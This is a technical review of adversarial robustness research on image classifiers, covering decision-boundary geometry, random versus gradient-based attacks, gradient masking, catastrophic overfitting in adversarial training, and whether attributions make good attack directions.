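Since R is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule directly. For each of 1,000 images, they drew a random subspace and used a method similar to DeepFool to find the smallest perturbation in it. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the measured size divided by the predicted size. The last column is calculated for a single flat boundary and accounts for some random subspaces containing more of the gradient than others.

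| Network | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/100 | Flat boundary, m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | about 1.1 ± 0.3 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.02 ± 0.13 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |

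The rule is accurate to within 10% on average. On MNIST, the choice of subspace explains all of the scatter. On ImageNet, the scatter is three to four times what a flat boundary would give, so the boundary's shape matters there, but the average is only 4% off. The search can overestimate both lengths in the ratio, so some of its errors may cancel.

Fawzi and colleagues also built a subspace from shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with d/m = 228. Adding an invisible combination of these words to a photograph made a network label it "pineapple". Although this subspace isn't random, the result shows that an attacker can fool a network by combining a small set of patterns chosen without looking at the gradient.

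Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, instead fixed the size and measured how often PGD succeeded in random subspaces, using networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The success rate depended almost entirely on ε√(m/d) under an L2 limit, as the rule implies, but it depended on ε·m/d under an L∞ limit. This is because an L∞ attack changes a linear output by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, and a random subset of m pixels contains about m/d of that sum. An attacker who can change only 1% of the colour values therefore needs about 10 times the L2 size but 100 times the L∞ size.

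An attacker can do better than a random subspace. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) derives lower bounds on the share of images that an attacker can fool within a given subspace. The bounds improve as the subspace captures more of the gradient. A subspace built from the few directions in which the gradients of many images vary most can capture a large share. Random choices still work well in practice. The paper cites an ImageNet attack that changes as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates out of about 150,000 and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time.

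### Noise tilted towards an attack

Rossolini starts from a finished attack and asks how much of its direction random noise needs in order to fool the network. For a correctly classified image, the calculation works as follows:

1. Run the attack. Record the size of its perturbation δ in the attack's own norm, and divide δ by its L2 length to get the direction v.
2. Draw a vector z with an independent standard normal number for every pixel, and form ξ = κv + z.
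3. Rescale ξ to the size of the attack, add it to the image and classify the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new draws of z. The share of wrong predictions is the directional perturbation risk.

With κ = 0, the attack has no influence and the noise is the usual random control. As κ grows, the noise approaches the attack itself. In a two-dimensional illustration with κ = 5, two successful attacks on the same point had risks of 0.47 and 1.00, because the first pointed near the edge of the failure region and the second into the middle of it.

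In image space, z has a length of about √d, so the cosine of the angle between the noise and the attack is about

κ / √(d + κ²).

Rossolini proposes κ* = d^(1/4) as a reference value, which is 19.7 for a 224 × 224 colour image (about 19 in the paper) and 7.4 for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the cosine at κ* is 0.05, so the noise is typically at 87° to the attack instead of 90°. Under an L2 limit, the noise moves the image 5% as far along v as the attack does. If the attack points straight at a flat boundary, noise with a given κ gets about as close to the boundary as the best step in a random subspace of κ² dimensions. At κ* on ImageNet, that subspace has 388 dimensions.

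Uniform noise, the case κ = 0, rarely causes a failure. Rossolini drew between 2 and 700,000 perturbations per image and counted an image as misclassified if any of them fooled a ResNet-50. On both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, even 700,000 draws fooled the network on far fewer images than the attacks did, except at large ε. If none of the 700,000 draws fools the network on an image, the 95% upper confidence bound on that image's failure probability is about 4 in a million.

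### An attack that aims for broad failure regions

If the aim is to find a direction that still works when mostly noise surrounds it, the attacker can optimise for that. Rossolini's directional noisy attack changes where PGD takes its gradients:

1. In the first round, draw ten random points within distance ε of the image and add up the loss gradients there.
2. In later rounds, take the direction of the current perturbation, draw ten noise vectors tilted towards it with a chosen strength κ_adv, and rescale them to the perturbation's current size. Add each to the original image, clip the pixel values, and add up the gradients at these ten points.
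3. Normalise the sum and add the update vector from the previous round, which gives the attack momentum.
4. Multiply the resulting vector by ε/10 and add it to the perturbation, then bring the perturbation back within the size limit and the valid pixel range. Because of the momentum, steps after the first round can be longer than ε/10.
5. Repeat for ten rounds in total.

The first round is close to SmoothGrad applied to the loss. In later rounds, a very large κ_adv would put all ten points at the current adversarial image, as in PGD, while κ_adv = 0 would spread them evenly around the original. Rossolini used κ_adv = 100 on ImageNet. The whole attack computes 100 gradients, compared with 20 for 20-step PGD.

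### Stronger attacks with lower risk

Rossolini tested the attacks on 2,000 ImageNet images and four networks, drawing 256 noise samples per image to estimate each risk. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 with an L∞ limit of 8/255. The last two columns give the κ at which the average risk reaches 25% and the typical angle between the noise and the attack at that κ.

| Attack | Success rate | Risk at κ* | κ for 25% risk | Angle |
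|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step sign attack | 0.909 | 0.144 | 33 | 85° |
| Ten sign steps with momentum | 1.000 | 0.118 | 37 | 85° |
| PGD, 5 steps | 1.000 | 0.036 | 135 | 71° |
| PGD, 20 steps | 1.000 | 0.031 | 165 | 67° |
| Directional noisy attack | 0.995 | 0.178 | 26 | 86° |

PGD with 20 steps fooled the network on every image, but noise tilted towards its perturbations did so only 3.1% of the time. The one-step attack failed on 9% of images, yet noise tilted towards its perturbations fooled the network more than four times as often as noise tilted towards PGD's. At κ = 0 the attack direction has no effect on the noise, so the difference must come from the directions. The one-step attack had a higher risk and a lower success rate than PGD for all four ImageNet networks, at both sizes tested in each norm, and for both CIFAR-10 networks.

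The absolute risks under L∞ are harder to interpret, because Gaussian noise scaled to an L∞ limit has a much smaller L2 norm than a sign step. Noise made of random signs would probably have caused more misclassifications. The L2 results don't have this problem and show the same reversal. With ε = 1.0, the risk for ResNet-50 was 0.053 for 20-step PGD and 0.117 for the weaker one-step attack.

Rossolini concludes that PGD exploits extremely narrow sets of directions, while weaker attacks can point to broader failure regions. These sets are narrow only in a relative sense, since noise at 67° to the PGD perturbation still fooled ResNet-50 a quarter of the time. A low risk at κ* also does not mean that a little noise would ruin the attack, because adding noise with the same L2 norm as the attack gives a direction corresponding to κ = √d. On ImageNet this is 388, far above the 165 at which PGD's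 risk reaches 25%.

The reversal could not happen with a single flat boundary and an L2 limit, because success and risk would both rise as the attack pointed more directly at the boundary. So either the boundary curves or there are several rival classes. PGD adapts to gradients at the points it passes through, which may differ from the gradients in the surrounding noise. It also keeps raising the loss after the prediction has changed, so its final direction may favour a class whose boundary isn't the nearest. The nearest boundary matters most at κ*, where the noise covers only a small fraction of the attack's distance along v. A low risk may therefore mean that the attack direction crosses a boundary only at a large distance, rather than that the failure region is thin.

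A strong attack need not have a low risk. The momentum attack fooled ResNet-50 on every image and had nearly the same risk as the one-step attack. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-32, with ε = 1.0 in L2, the directional noisy attack with κ_adv = 10 had a success rate of 0.95 and a risk of 0.43. The one-step attack had a success rate of 0.634 and a risk of 0.231. Raising κ_adv to 100 increased the directional noisy attack's success rate to 0.999 but lowered its risk to 0.252, so there is some trade-off between success rate and risk.

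### Is κ* close to random?

Rossolini describes κ* as well within the range where noise dominates, which is true of the angle. But the risk at κ* does not estimate how often random noise of the same size would fool the network, because a uniformly random direction would almost never be so close to the attack. On ImageNet, the chance of a cosine of 0.05 or more is about 10⁻⁸⁶, and on CIFAR-10 the chance of reaching the corresponding value of 0.13 is about 10⁻¹³.

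The empirical case for κ* is that it ranks images by risk much as uniform noise does. For the directional noisy attack, Rossolini compared each image's risk at various κ with its risk at κ = 0. The rank correlation was high for small κ, still relatively high at κ*, and fell quickly beyond it. Images with a high risk at κ = 5 were mostly ones the network had classified with low confidence, as expected if they lie close to a boundary. At κ = 50, many confidently classified images also had a high risk.

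A correlation between rankings supports using κ* to find the more vulnerable images, but it gives no reason to prefer d^(1/4) to nearby values. Rossolini calls d^(1/4) a convenient reference point and says the conclusions don't depend on its exact value. The table supports this for the comparison between PGD and the one-step attack, which has the same result whether one fixes κ or fixes the risk at 25%.

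### One failing point or many

*How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) gives a reason to care about the size of failure regions. Suppose a defence removes 99% of the dangerous perturbations around every image. A perfect attack would still find one of the remaining 1%, so the defence would score zero, the same as no defence. Scoring it with a weaker attack isn't a good remedy, because many defences stop weak attacks merely by making gradients useless.

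Olivier and Raj's alternative, adversarial sparsity, keeps the attack strong but restricts where it can search. For L2 attacks, they draw a random direction and run PGD only among perturbations within a certain angle of it. They use binary search to find the smallest angle at which PGD succeeds, and sparsity is the average of that angle over about 100 random directions. In the CIFAR-10 example with a flat boundary at 0.05 and ε = 1, the angle is only about 3°, although random steps rarely succeed. They found that most defences already broken by strong attacks hadn't reduced the number of harmful perturbations at all. Data augmentation did reduce it, but not by enough to improve accuracy under a strong attack.

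None of this helps a defender whose opponent can choose every pixel. The opponent needs only one perturbation that works, so a narrow failure region is as dangerous as a broad one. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defence is effective only if no attack gets past it. The right measure against such an opponent is therefore the success rate of the strongest available attack.

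Carlini and colleagues also argue for worst-case tests when nobody is attacking the system. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials, whereas a strong attack might find it directly. But a successful attack doesn't show whether random noise would cause the same failure once in a hundred trials or almost never. Estimating that probability requires testing with uniform noise or calculating it from the shape of the decision boundary.

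## What the gaps in attack success say about the classifier near an image

Each gap in attack success that Torop and colleagues measured is evidence about the shape of the classifier near an image, but each gap also has other possible explanations. Measuring decision boundaries directly can settle whether some of those explanations are correct.

### Attributions against random directions

If a step along an attribution changes far more predictions than a random step of the same size, the classifier's output is much more sensitive in the attribution direction than in a typical one. This is true of almost any classifier with thousands of inputs, including a linear one with random weights, so a large gap is not evidence of anything peculiar to trained networks.

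The gap also doesn't show that the boundary is far away in other directions, because random steps can usually fail whether the classifier is sensitive along one direction or fifty. Suppose the boundary is only 0.1 away from a CIFAR-10 image in every direction within a 50-dimensional subspace. A random step typically has only √(50/3,072), or 13%, of its length in that subspace. For a step of size 0.4 that is 0.05, so the step would usually fail to reach the boundary.

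The success rates themselves are more informative than the gaps about the distance from an image to the decision boundary. If an attack of size ε succeeds, a boundary lies within ε of the image, whatever the result of the random control. A failed random step provides almost no evidence about this distance.

The gap may also arise mostly because the attribution has a smooth or striped pattern that would disturb the network on any image. Adding one image's attribution to other images would test this.

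### Smoothed against raw gradients

A linear output has the same gradient everywhere, so averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image doesn't change it. If the smoothed gradient gives a better attack than the plain gradient, the gradient must vary near the image. It probably varies over distances shorter than the attack moves the image, and SmoothGrad's growing lead on CIFAR-10 supports this.

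But the softmax is curved even when the logits are linear. The raw gradient gives little weight to a rival class with a low probability, even if its logit rises steeply and its boundary is the nearest. Some noisy copies of the image make that class more probable, so the smoothed gradient can give it more weight and point closer to the nearest boundary. SmoothGrad could then outperform the raw gradient even though every boundary is flat. Rounding in a saturated softmax could have the same effect. Attacking the margin over one fixed rival class would rule out both explanations, because smoothing does not change the gradient of a linear margin.

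A more direct test is to measure how far the gradient turns along the step. *SORA* does this for the gradient of the loss, using the cosine of the angle between the gradients before and after an attack step. A short step of size α in direction v changes the gradient from g to about g + αHv, so

1 − cos ≈ (α²/2) ‖(Hv)⊥‖² / ‖g‖²,

where (Hv)⊥ is the part of Hv at right angles to g. During training on CIFAR-10, the gradient often turned more along the attack than under random noise. Part of this difference comes from size, because the noise was uniform within the L∞ limit and so had only about 58% of the L2 length of a full sign step. By the formula, that alone would cut 1 − cos to a third.

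### Second-order against first-order attacks

When adding a Hessian improves an attack of size ε, the classifier's curvature within ε of the image is large enough to affect the attack and regular enough for a quadratic to describe. Most of Torop and colleagues' gains were successful attacks on only a few more images, so they are weak evidence of this.

A gain in attack success also doesn't show that the decision boundary is curved. These attacks use the Hessian of the softmax probability, and that probability is curved even if all the boundaries are flat. With several rival classes, this curvature can redirect the attack from one flat boundary to another.

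The absence of a gain is just as ambiguous. If the output curves equally in every direction, the best step still follows the gradient, however strong the curvature. The same happens if the gradient is an eigenvector of the Hessian and no other direction has lower curvature. A noisy Hessian estimate or a step that is too long can also hide the benefit of real curvature.

### Measuring the boundary directly

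Paiton and colleagues located the boundary itself around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the predicted class. They then searched for the smallest one perpendicular to the first, then the smallest one perpendicular to both, and continued until they had 50. Each search minimised

1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖,

where L is the cross-entropy loss and κ sets the penalty on length. The solver accepted only perturbations that caused an error, kept all pixel values valid and were perpendicular to the earlier ones. It may miss the true minimum, so the distances are upper estimates.

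The table compares an ordinary network with one adversarially trained at an L2 size of 0.5. For each search, it gives the percentage of the 100 images for which the perturbation found was no longer than the stated distance. Each percentage is an accuracy reported by Paiton and colleagues divided by that network's accuracy on unaltered images.

| L2 distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 2nd | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 2nd | Adversarially trained, 10th |
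|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 89 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 19 |
| 2.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 81 |

For the ordinary network, 89 of the 100 images have ten perpendicular directions that all reach a boundary within 0.25. The distance to the boundary rises fastest over the first few directions. Perturbations against the ordinary network are still hard to see at the fiftieth direction, while those against the adversarially trained network become noticeable at about the twentieth.

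The sensitive directions are few compared with 3,072, but there are at least dozens. The search stopped at 50 to save computation, so nobody knows how many more exist. The failure of random steps is not evidence that the boundary is far away.

The 50 perpendicular directions that reach a boundary, at slowly growing distances, strongly suggest that the boundary curves around the image. A CIFAR-10 image has nine rival classes, so if the boundaries were flat, there would be at most nine of them. If every search found the true minimum, a tenth perpendicular direction would never reach a boundary. An imperfect search could find a few more than nine, so this is not proof. Fawzi and colleagues found that boundaries behave as if nearly flat, but they searched in random subspaces, so their finding doesn't conflict with this.

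Paiton and colleagues also sampled 100 random directions within each subspace and searched for the boundary along each one. The boundary was usually not much further away than along the 50 original directions. They conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions, which contradicts Szegedy and colleagues' idea of isolated pockets. However, they counted only boundary points with valid pixel values, and in some subspaces of the ordinary network, as few as 40% of the sampled directions had one. In the other directions, the image left the valid range before reaching a boundary. On MNIST, where most pixels are already at the edge of that range, this happened for 90% of directions in the ordinary network's six-dimensional subspaces. The evidence for continuous regions is therefore weaker than the evidence that the boundary is close in many directions.

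### Where the boundary curves

Paiton and colleagues found that boundaries curve more in adversarial subspaces than in random ones, using networks with ELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. At a point on the boundary, they computed the principal curvatures, which describe how sharply the surface bends in each of a set of perpendicular directions. They then restricted the calculation to either an adversarial or a random subspace.

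The finding supports the idea that an attack can use curvature that random steps mostly miss. But the method partly guarantees this result, because a decision boundary that is close to the image in many perpendicular directions has to bend. The measurements make it plausible that a second-order attack would be useful, but they don't show how large the gain should be, especially on ReLU networks like those of Torop and colleagues.

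Paiton and colleagues say that earlier curvature formulas were wrong and test them on spheres, whose curvature is known. The errors reported for a formula from a 2016 paper by Poole and colleagues exactly match the effect of adding a single zero to otherwise correct curvatures, which hardly matters in 3,072 dimensions. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis had much larger errors, up to 150,000 where the true curvature was 0.1, because it doesn't normalise the gradient when projecting onto the boundary.

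Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it, especially near them. It reduced curvature less in random subspaces than in adversarial ones. The training method mattered more than the architecture or the accuracy on test images. A pair of much larger networks gave similar results, although Paiton and colleagues measured curvature around only ten images for that pair.

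### When gradient attacks barely beat random ones

On a defended network, gradient and random attacks may have similar success rates. This could be because the network is robust and nearly linear, because it hides useful gradients, or because its training overfitted to one attack size. The table shows the expected results of further tests in each case.

| Cause | One-step attack as ε grows | Iterated attack of the same size | Gradient-free search |
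|---|---|---|---|
| Robust and nearly linear | Success rises steadily | Slightly better than one step | Worse than the gradient attack |
| Masked gradients | Success may stay low | May also fail | May beat the gradient attack |
| Overfitting to one size | Success rises and falls | Far better than one step | Should beat the one-step attack |

In a robust network, the gap is small at small ε because neither attack reaches the boundary. For the adversarially trained network in Paiton and colleagues' study, a search at an L2 size of 0.25 found an error for only 12% of images, so no attack is likely to beat random steps by much more than 12 percentage points. At 2.0, the search found an error for 97%. A random step of that size would almost never cross a flat boundary at distance 1, so the gap should widen as ε grows. If the network is also nearly linear, a single gradient step should do almost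 as well as PGD.

### Masked gradients

Gradient masking means that a network's gradients are of little use for finding adversarial examples, whether by design or by accident. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists three forms: gradients that are missing or incorrect, gradients that depend on randomness at test time, and gradients that are too small or too large to use. The rounded gradients of a saturated softmax are an example of accidental masking.

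Gradient masking makes adversarial examples harder to find with gradients but, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) emphasises, doesn't remove them. An attribution step along a masked gradient may then do no better than a random one, even though the decision boundary is close.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes five warning signs:

- One-step attacks beat iterated ones.
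- Attacks without access to the gradients beat attacks with access.
- Attacks with no size limit fail on some images.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more draws, finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- Raising the size limit doesn't raise the success rate.

Failing to find an adversarial example by random sampling is only weak evidence that the gradients are sound. On a CIFAR-10 image, 100,000 random steps of size ε cross a flat boundary about once if the boundary is 0.077ε away. On a 224 × 224 colour image, the boundary must be within about 0.011ε for the same number of steps to cross it once. A CIFAR-10 network with useless gradients and a flat boundary 0.2ε away would easily pass this test.

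Passing all five tests doesn't rule out masking either. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examined Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside the network. The defence showed none of the five signs, yet it was vulnerable to an attack that averaged the gradient over the network's randomness. The paper attributes most of the defence's apparent robustness to masking.

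That attack resembles SmoothGrad, which averages over noise in the image instead. A large gap in attack success between smoothed and raw gradients can therefore result from masking as well as from ordinary curvature. If a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack also beats the raw gradient by a wide margin, masking becomes more likely.

### Overfitting to one attack size

Adversarial training tries to find weights θ that minimise the worst loss within the size limit:

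min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Iterated attacks approximate the inner maximum well but take a lot of computation. Training with a single FGSM step is much faster, but it can fail suddenly, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. Within a few epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above accuracy on unaltered images.

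*SORA* tested such a network at attack sizes not used in training. The table shows the percent accuracy of two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with FGSM and one with ten-step PGD, both at 8/255 in L∞.

| ε | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | PGD-trained, under FGSM | PGD-trained, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.2 | 0.2 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| 5/255 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 63.1 |
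| 9/255 | 58.1 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 45.9 |
| 13/255 | 49.3 | 0.1 | 40.7 | 30.3 |
| 17/255 | 41.2 | 0.0 | 31.5 | 17.0 |

At 5/255, the FGSM-trained network looks far more robust than the PGD-trained one. At 3/255, the same kind of attack makes the FGSM-trained network misclassify most images. *SORA* calls this epsilon overfitting. The network has learned to correctly classify the points that the fixed training step reaches, but not the points between them and the original image. Someone who compared an attribution with random directions only at 5/255 could easily conclude that the gradient contained little information.

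A quadratic shows how a longer step can do less damage. Suppose the loss along the attack direction starts with slope s and has curvature −c:

L(t) − L(0) = st − ½ct².

The loss peaks at t = s/c, returns to its starting value at 2s/c and then falls below it. The network in the table becomes less accurate again at sizes above 5/255, so a quadratic describes only the first part of the path.

The training method in *SORA* estimates where this peak lies. If the slope falls from s to s′ over a step of size α and keeps falling at the same rate, it reaches zero at

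α / (1 − s′/s).

For example, if a step of 2/255 reduces the slope by 40%, the peak is at 5/255. Training already requires a gradient at the attacked image, so the estimate adds almost no computation. The method replaces α in the numerator with a constant, uses a running average of s′/s from earlier batches, and draws each pixel's step size at random up to the estimated limit. On PathMNIST, a dataset of colon tissue images, the method reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.4% for FGSM training.

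The cosine between gradients before and after a step was also an early warning sign. In one training run, it began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had already found ImageNet networks that did better on attacked images than on clean ones, and called this "label leaking". They explained that the attack uses the true label, so the network can learn to recognise regularities in how the perturbation was made. *SORA* instead emphasises the shape of the loss. Both explanations involve training on perturbations with too little variety. If either is right, attack success at the perturbation size used in training should be a poor guide to the success of other attacks.

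### Training for lower curvature

Another approach penalises curvature during training. Computing full Hessians would take too long, so most methods estimate nonlinearity from a few nearby points. GradAlign, which *SORA* uses for comparison, penalises the angle between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy. ELLE draws two random points near the image and a third on the line between them. If the loss were linear, its value at the third point would be the weighted average of its values at the other two. ELLE penalises the squared difference between the actual value and that average.

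On CIFAR-10, GradAlign and ELLE both prevented the collapse. Under PGD at 3/255, networks trained with them were 71.6% and 71.4% accurate, slightly above the PGD-trained network's 70.5%. At 17/255, well beyond the training size, they reached only 10.5% and 8.0%, compared with 17.0% for the PGD-trained network. On PathMNIST, GradAlign reached at most 8.7% under PGD across five penalty strengths, while ELLE reached 44.2% at its best setting. Penalising how far the gradient turns under random noise is therefore not always enough to keep the loss well behaved along an attack.

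A classifier can have low curvature without being robust. A linear classifier, for example, has no curvature, but its boundary can be very close to the image. Low curvature makes the gradient reliable over longer distances, which helps both the attacker and anyone using the gradient as an attribution. To move the boundary further from the image, training must also increase the margin or reduce the margin's gradient.

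The choice of activation function also affects a network's curvature. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) trained networks with three families of smooth activations and varied how sharply the activations bend. Accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. The pattern held for two architectures, two datasets and three forms of adversarial training, although each setting had only one training run.

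The largest second derivative of SoftPlus is β/4, so this range corresponds to β between 16 and 40. These values may not be right for smoothing an existing ReLU network, because Yu and colleagues trained their networks with smooth activations from the start. The range may also depend on how a network scales the inputs to its neurons. Yu and colleagues explain the peak with the Hessian of the loss with respect to the network's weights. They didn't measure curvature in the space of images, so their result doesn't show that robust networks need a certain amount of that curvature.

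### The best robust classifiers

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 defended models listed on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the most robust model in each category and the best accuracy of any ordinary classifier tested there.

| Dataset and attack limit | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
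| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better results may exist elsewhere. The defended models were less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points depending on the category.

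All four leading models use a method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small variations of a trained network's internal features around their means. This could also hide gradients that are useful to an attack, so *MeanSparse* tested an attack designed to avoid changing the affected features. On a ResNet-18, this attack was stronger than 50-step PGD, but the method still made the network significantly more robust. RobustBench treats attacks designed for a particular defence as a complement to AutoAttack, and such attacks could still lower the scores in the table.

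Perfect accuracy under attack may be the wrong goal. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.7% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and predicted that more computation and data would not eliminate the remaining errors. People also failed to classify many of the attacked images that its best network got wrong. The attack may have changed what those images show, in which case the original labels no longer fit them.

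Networks this robust leave much less room for a gap in attack success between attributions and random directions. At an L2 size of 0.5, AutoAttack lowers the best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by only 8.2 percentage points, and a single attribution step is unlikely to lower it further. Repeating Torop and colleagues' comparison on a robust network would therefore require larger perturbations or many more than 200 images.

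## Whether a stronger attack means a better attribution

A gradient, with or without a Hessian, gives a local model of the network, which predicts how the output changes under any small perturbation. The attack is the perturbation of size ε for which the local model predicts the lowest output. If the local model is accurate, the real output should fall about as far as predicted, and no other perturbation of the same size should lower it much further. Torop and colleagues therefore use attacks to assess a gradient and Hessian rather than to produce an explanation.

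Inferring an accurate attribution from a successful attack is riskier. The attack tests the local model at only one point, and the only result is whether the prediction changed. For example, if a linear output has the gradient (3, −4), the attributions (3, −4) and (30, −40) give the same normalised attack, although the second predicts changes ten times too large.

### Average fit and worst-case behaviour

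Torop and colleagues also ran a test that does penalise wrong sizes. Their perturbation mean-squared error is the average squared gap between the local model and the network over a whole neighbourhood:

P-MSE = E[(f(x) + Gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ − f(x + δ))²], with δ uniform in the ball of radius ε.

The smoothed methods take G and H from the surrogate but the starting value f(x) from the network itself, so the error reflects only the derivatives. Averaging the squared gaps at points drawn at random from the ball estimates this error.

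Torop and colleagues tested 18 settings, combining three datasets, two kinds of output (the predicted class's logit and one neuron in the last hidden layer) and three radii (0.25, 0.5 and 1.0). They used 200 test images from each greyscale dataset and 100 from CIFAR-10. SmoothGrad combined with SmoothHess had the lowest error in all 18 settings. The table gives some of the results for logits.

| Local model | MNIST, ε = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.25 | CIFAR-10, ε = 1.0 |
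|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad + SmoothHess | 0.0000078 | 0.00098 | 0.12 |
| SoftPlus gradient + Hessian | 0.0000096 | 0.0021 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.000041 | 0.013 | 0.49 |
| SoftPlus gradient | 0.000041 | 0.013 | 0.52 |
| Raw gradient | 0.017 | 0.30 | 5.0 |

The errors vary widely between images. For the best method on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.25, the standard deviation is almost five times the mean, so a few images probably account for most of the average. But the same method also ranked first on a much larger network, ResNet-101, at all three radii.

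The methods rank differently by fit than by attack strength. The SoftPlus gradient and Hessian together fitted the network better than SmoothGrad alone in all 18 settings, yet SmoothGrad alone was usually the stronger attack. Adding SmoothHess to SmoothGrad cut the fitting error on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 13 at ε = 0.25, but the attack changed only a few more predictions, and at ε = 1.0 it became weaker.

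Much of this happens because the error is measured at random points. Like random steps, these mostly lie almost at right angles to the gradient, and the curvature along them is close to the average, tr(H)/d, so we can learn little from the error about the direction an attack takes. A matrix with this average curvature in every direction and no interactions between different pixels would predict the same average change as H, but the best attack would still follow the gradient. A Hessian can therefore improve the fit a great deal without improving the attack or getting any interaction between different pixels right.

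The two tests also used different outputs, with logits and neurons for the fit test and softmax probabilities for the attacks. The attacks needed far more smoothing too. At ε = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the best noise variance was 0.00018 for fit and more than four times that for the SmoothGrad attacks, with and without SmoothHess. Attacks depend on extreme rather than average behaviour, and no single surrogate in these experiments was best at both tasks.

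The raw gradient's errors are suspiciously large. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, its error was more than 900 times SmoothGrad's, although attacks with the two gradients changed the same number of predictions. For the logits, its error grows about fourfold whenever the radius doubles, as it would if the gradient were off by the same vector at every radius. The gradient at the image may really differ that much from the average nearby, but a scaling mistake in the calculation is also possible, because a gradient of the wrong length would produce the same pattern without weakening an attack. The comparisons among the smoothed methods are more trustworthy.

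### Integrated Gradients as an attack direction

Many popular attributions are not local derivatives at all. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, compares the image x with a baseline b, usually a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line between them and multiplies by the difference:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property known as completeness. For f(x) = 5x₁x₂ at (0.2, 0.2) with a black baseline, each pixel scores 0.1, and the total equals the output, 0.2.

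Attribution scores such as those from Integrated Gradients divide up the output's difference from its baseline value, and don't predict what a small change will do. Suppose an output equals x up to x = 0.5 and stays at 0.5 after that. At x = 0.9 the derivative is zero and a small change has no effect, but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of x = 0 gives a score of 0.5, because the output there is 0. Someone who wants to know why the output is high may find that score more useful than the derivative. A failed attack along the attribution direction doesn't make the score wrong, because the attack tests only the effect of a small change.

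Huang and Kong (2022), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients*, nevertheless turned these scores into an attack by repeatedly moving every pixel against the sign of its score. On a ResNet-50, the signs of the scores matched those of the raw gradient for 68% of pixels on average. In a second version, which integrates along a random zigzag path, they matched for 58%.

A sign step with only 58% of its signs correct is still much stronger than a random one. If correct signs are equally common among large and small derivatives, a step with a share p of correct signs has 2p − 1 of the full sign attack's first-order effect. That is 36% for the straight path and 16% for the zigzag path, while random signs on a 224 × 224 colour image typically have well under 1%. An attribution that is only slightly better than a coin toss at predicting each sign can therefore beat the random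 control easily, because the small advantages add up over 150,528 values.

With enough steps, both versions and the competing attacks fooled the ResNet-50 on every image, so success on that network couldn't rank them. Huang and Kong focused more on whether the altered images also fooled other networks. With an L∞ limit of 0.03, the straight-path version fooled five other networks 31.7% of the time on average. The zigzag version, which agreed less with the ResNet-50's gradient, fooled them 52.8% of the time. Such transfer depends on what networks have in common, so it is a poor measure of how faithfully an attribution describes one of them.

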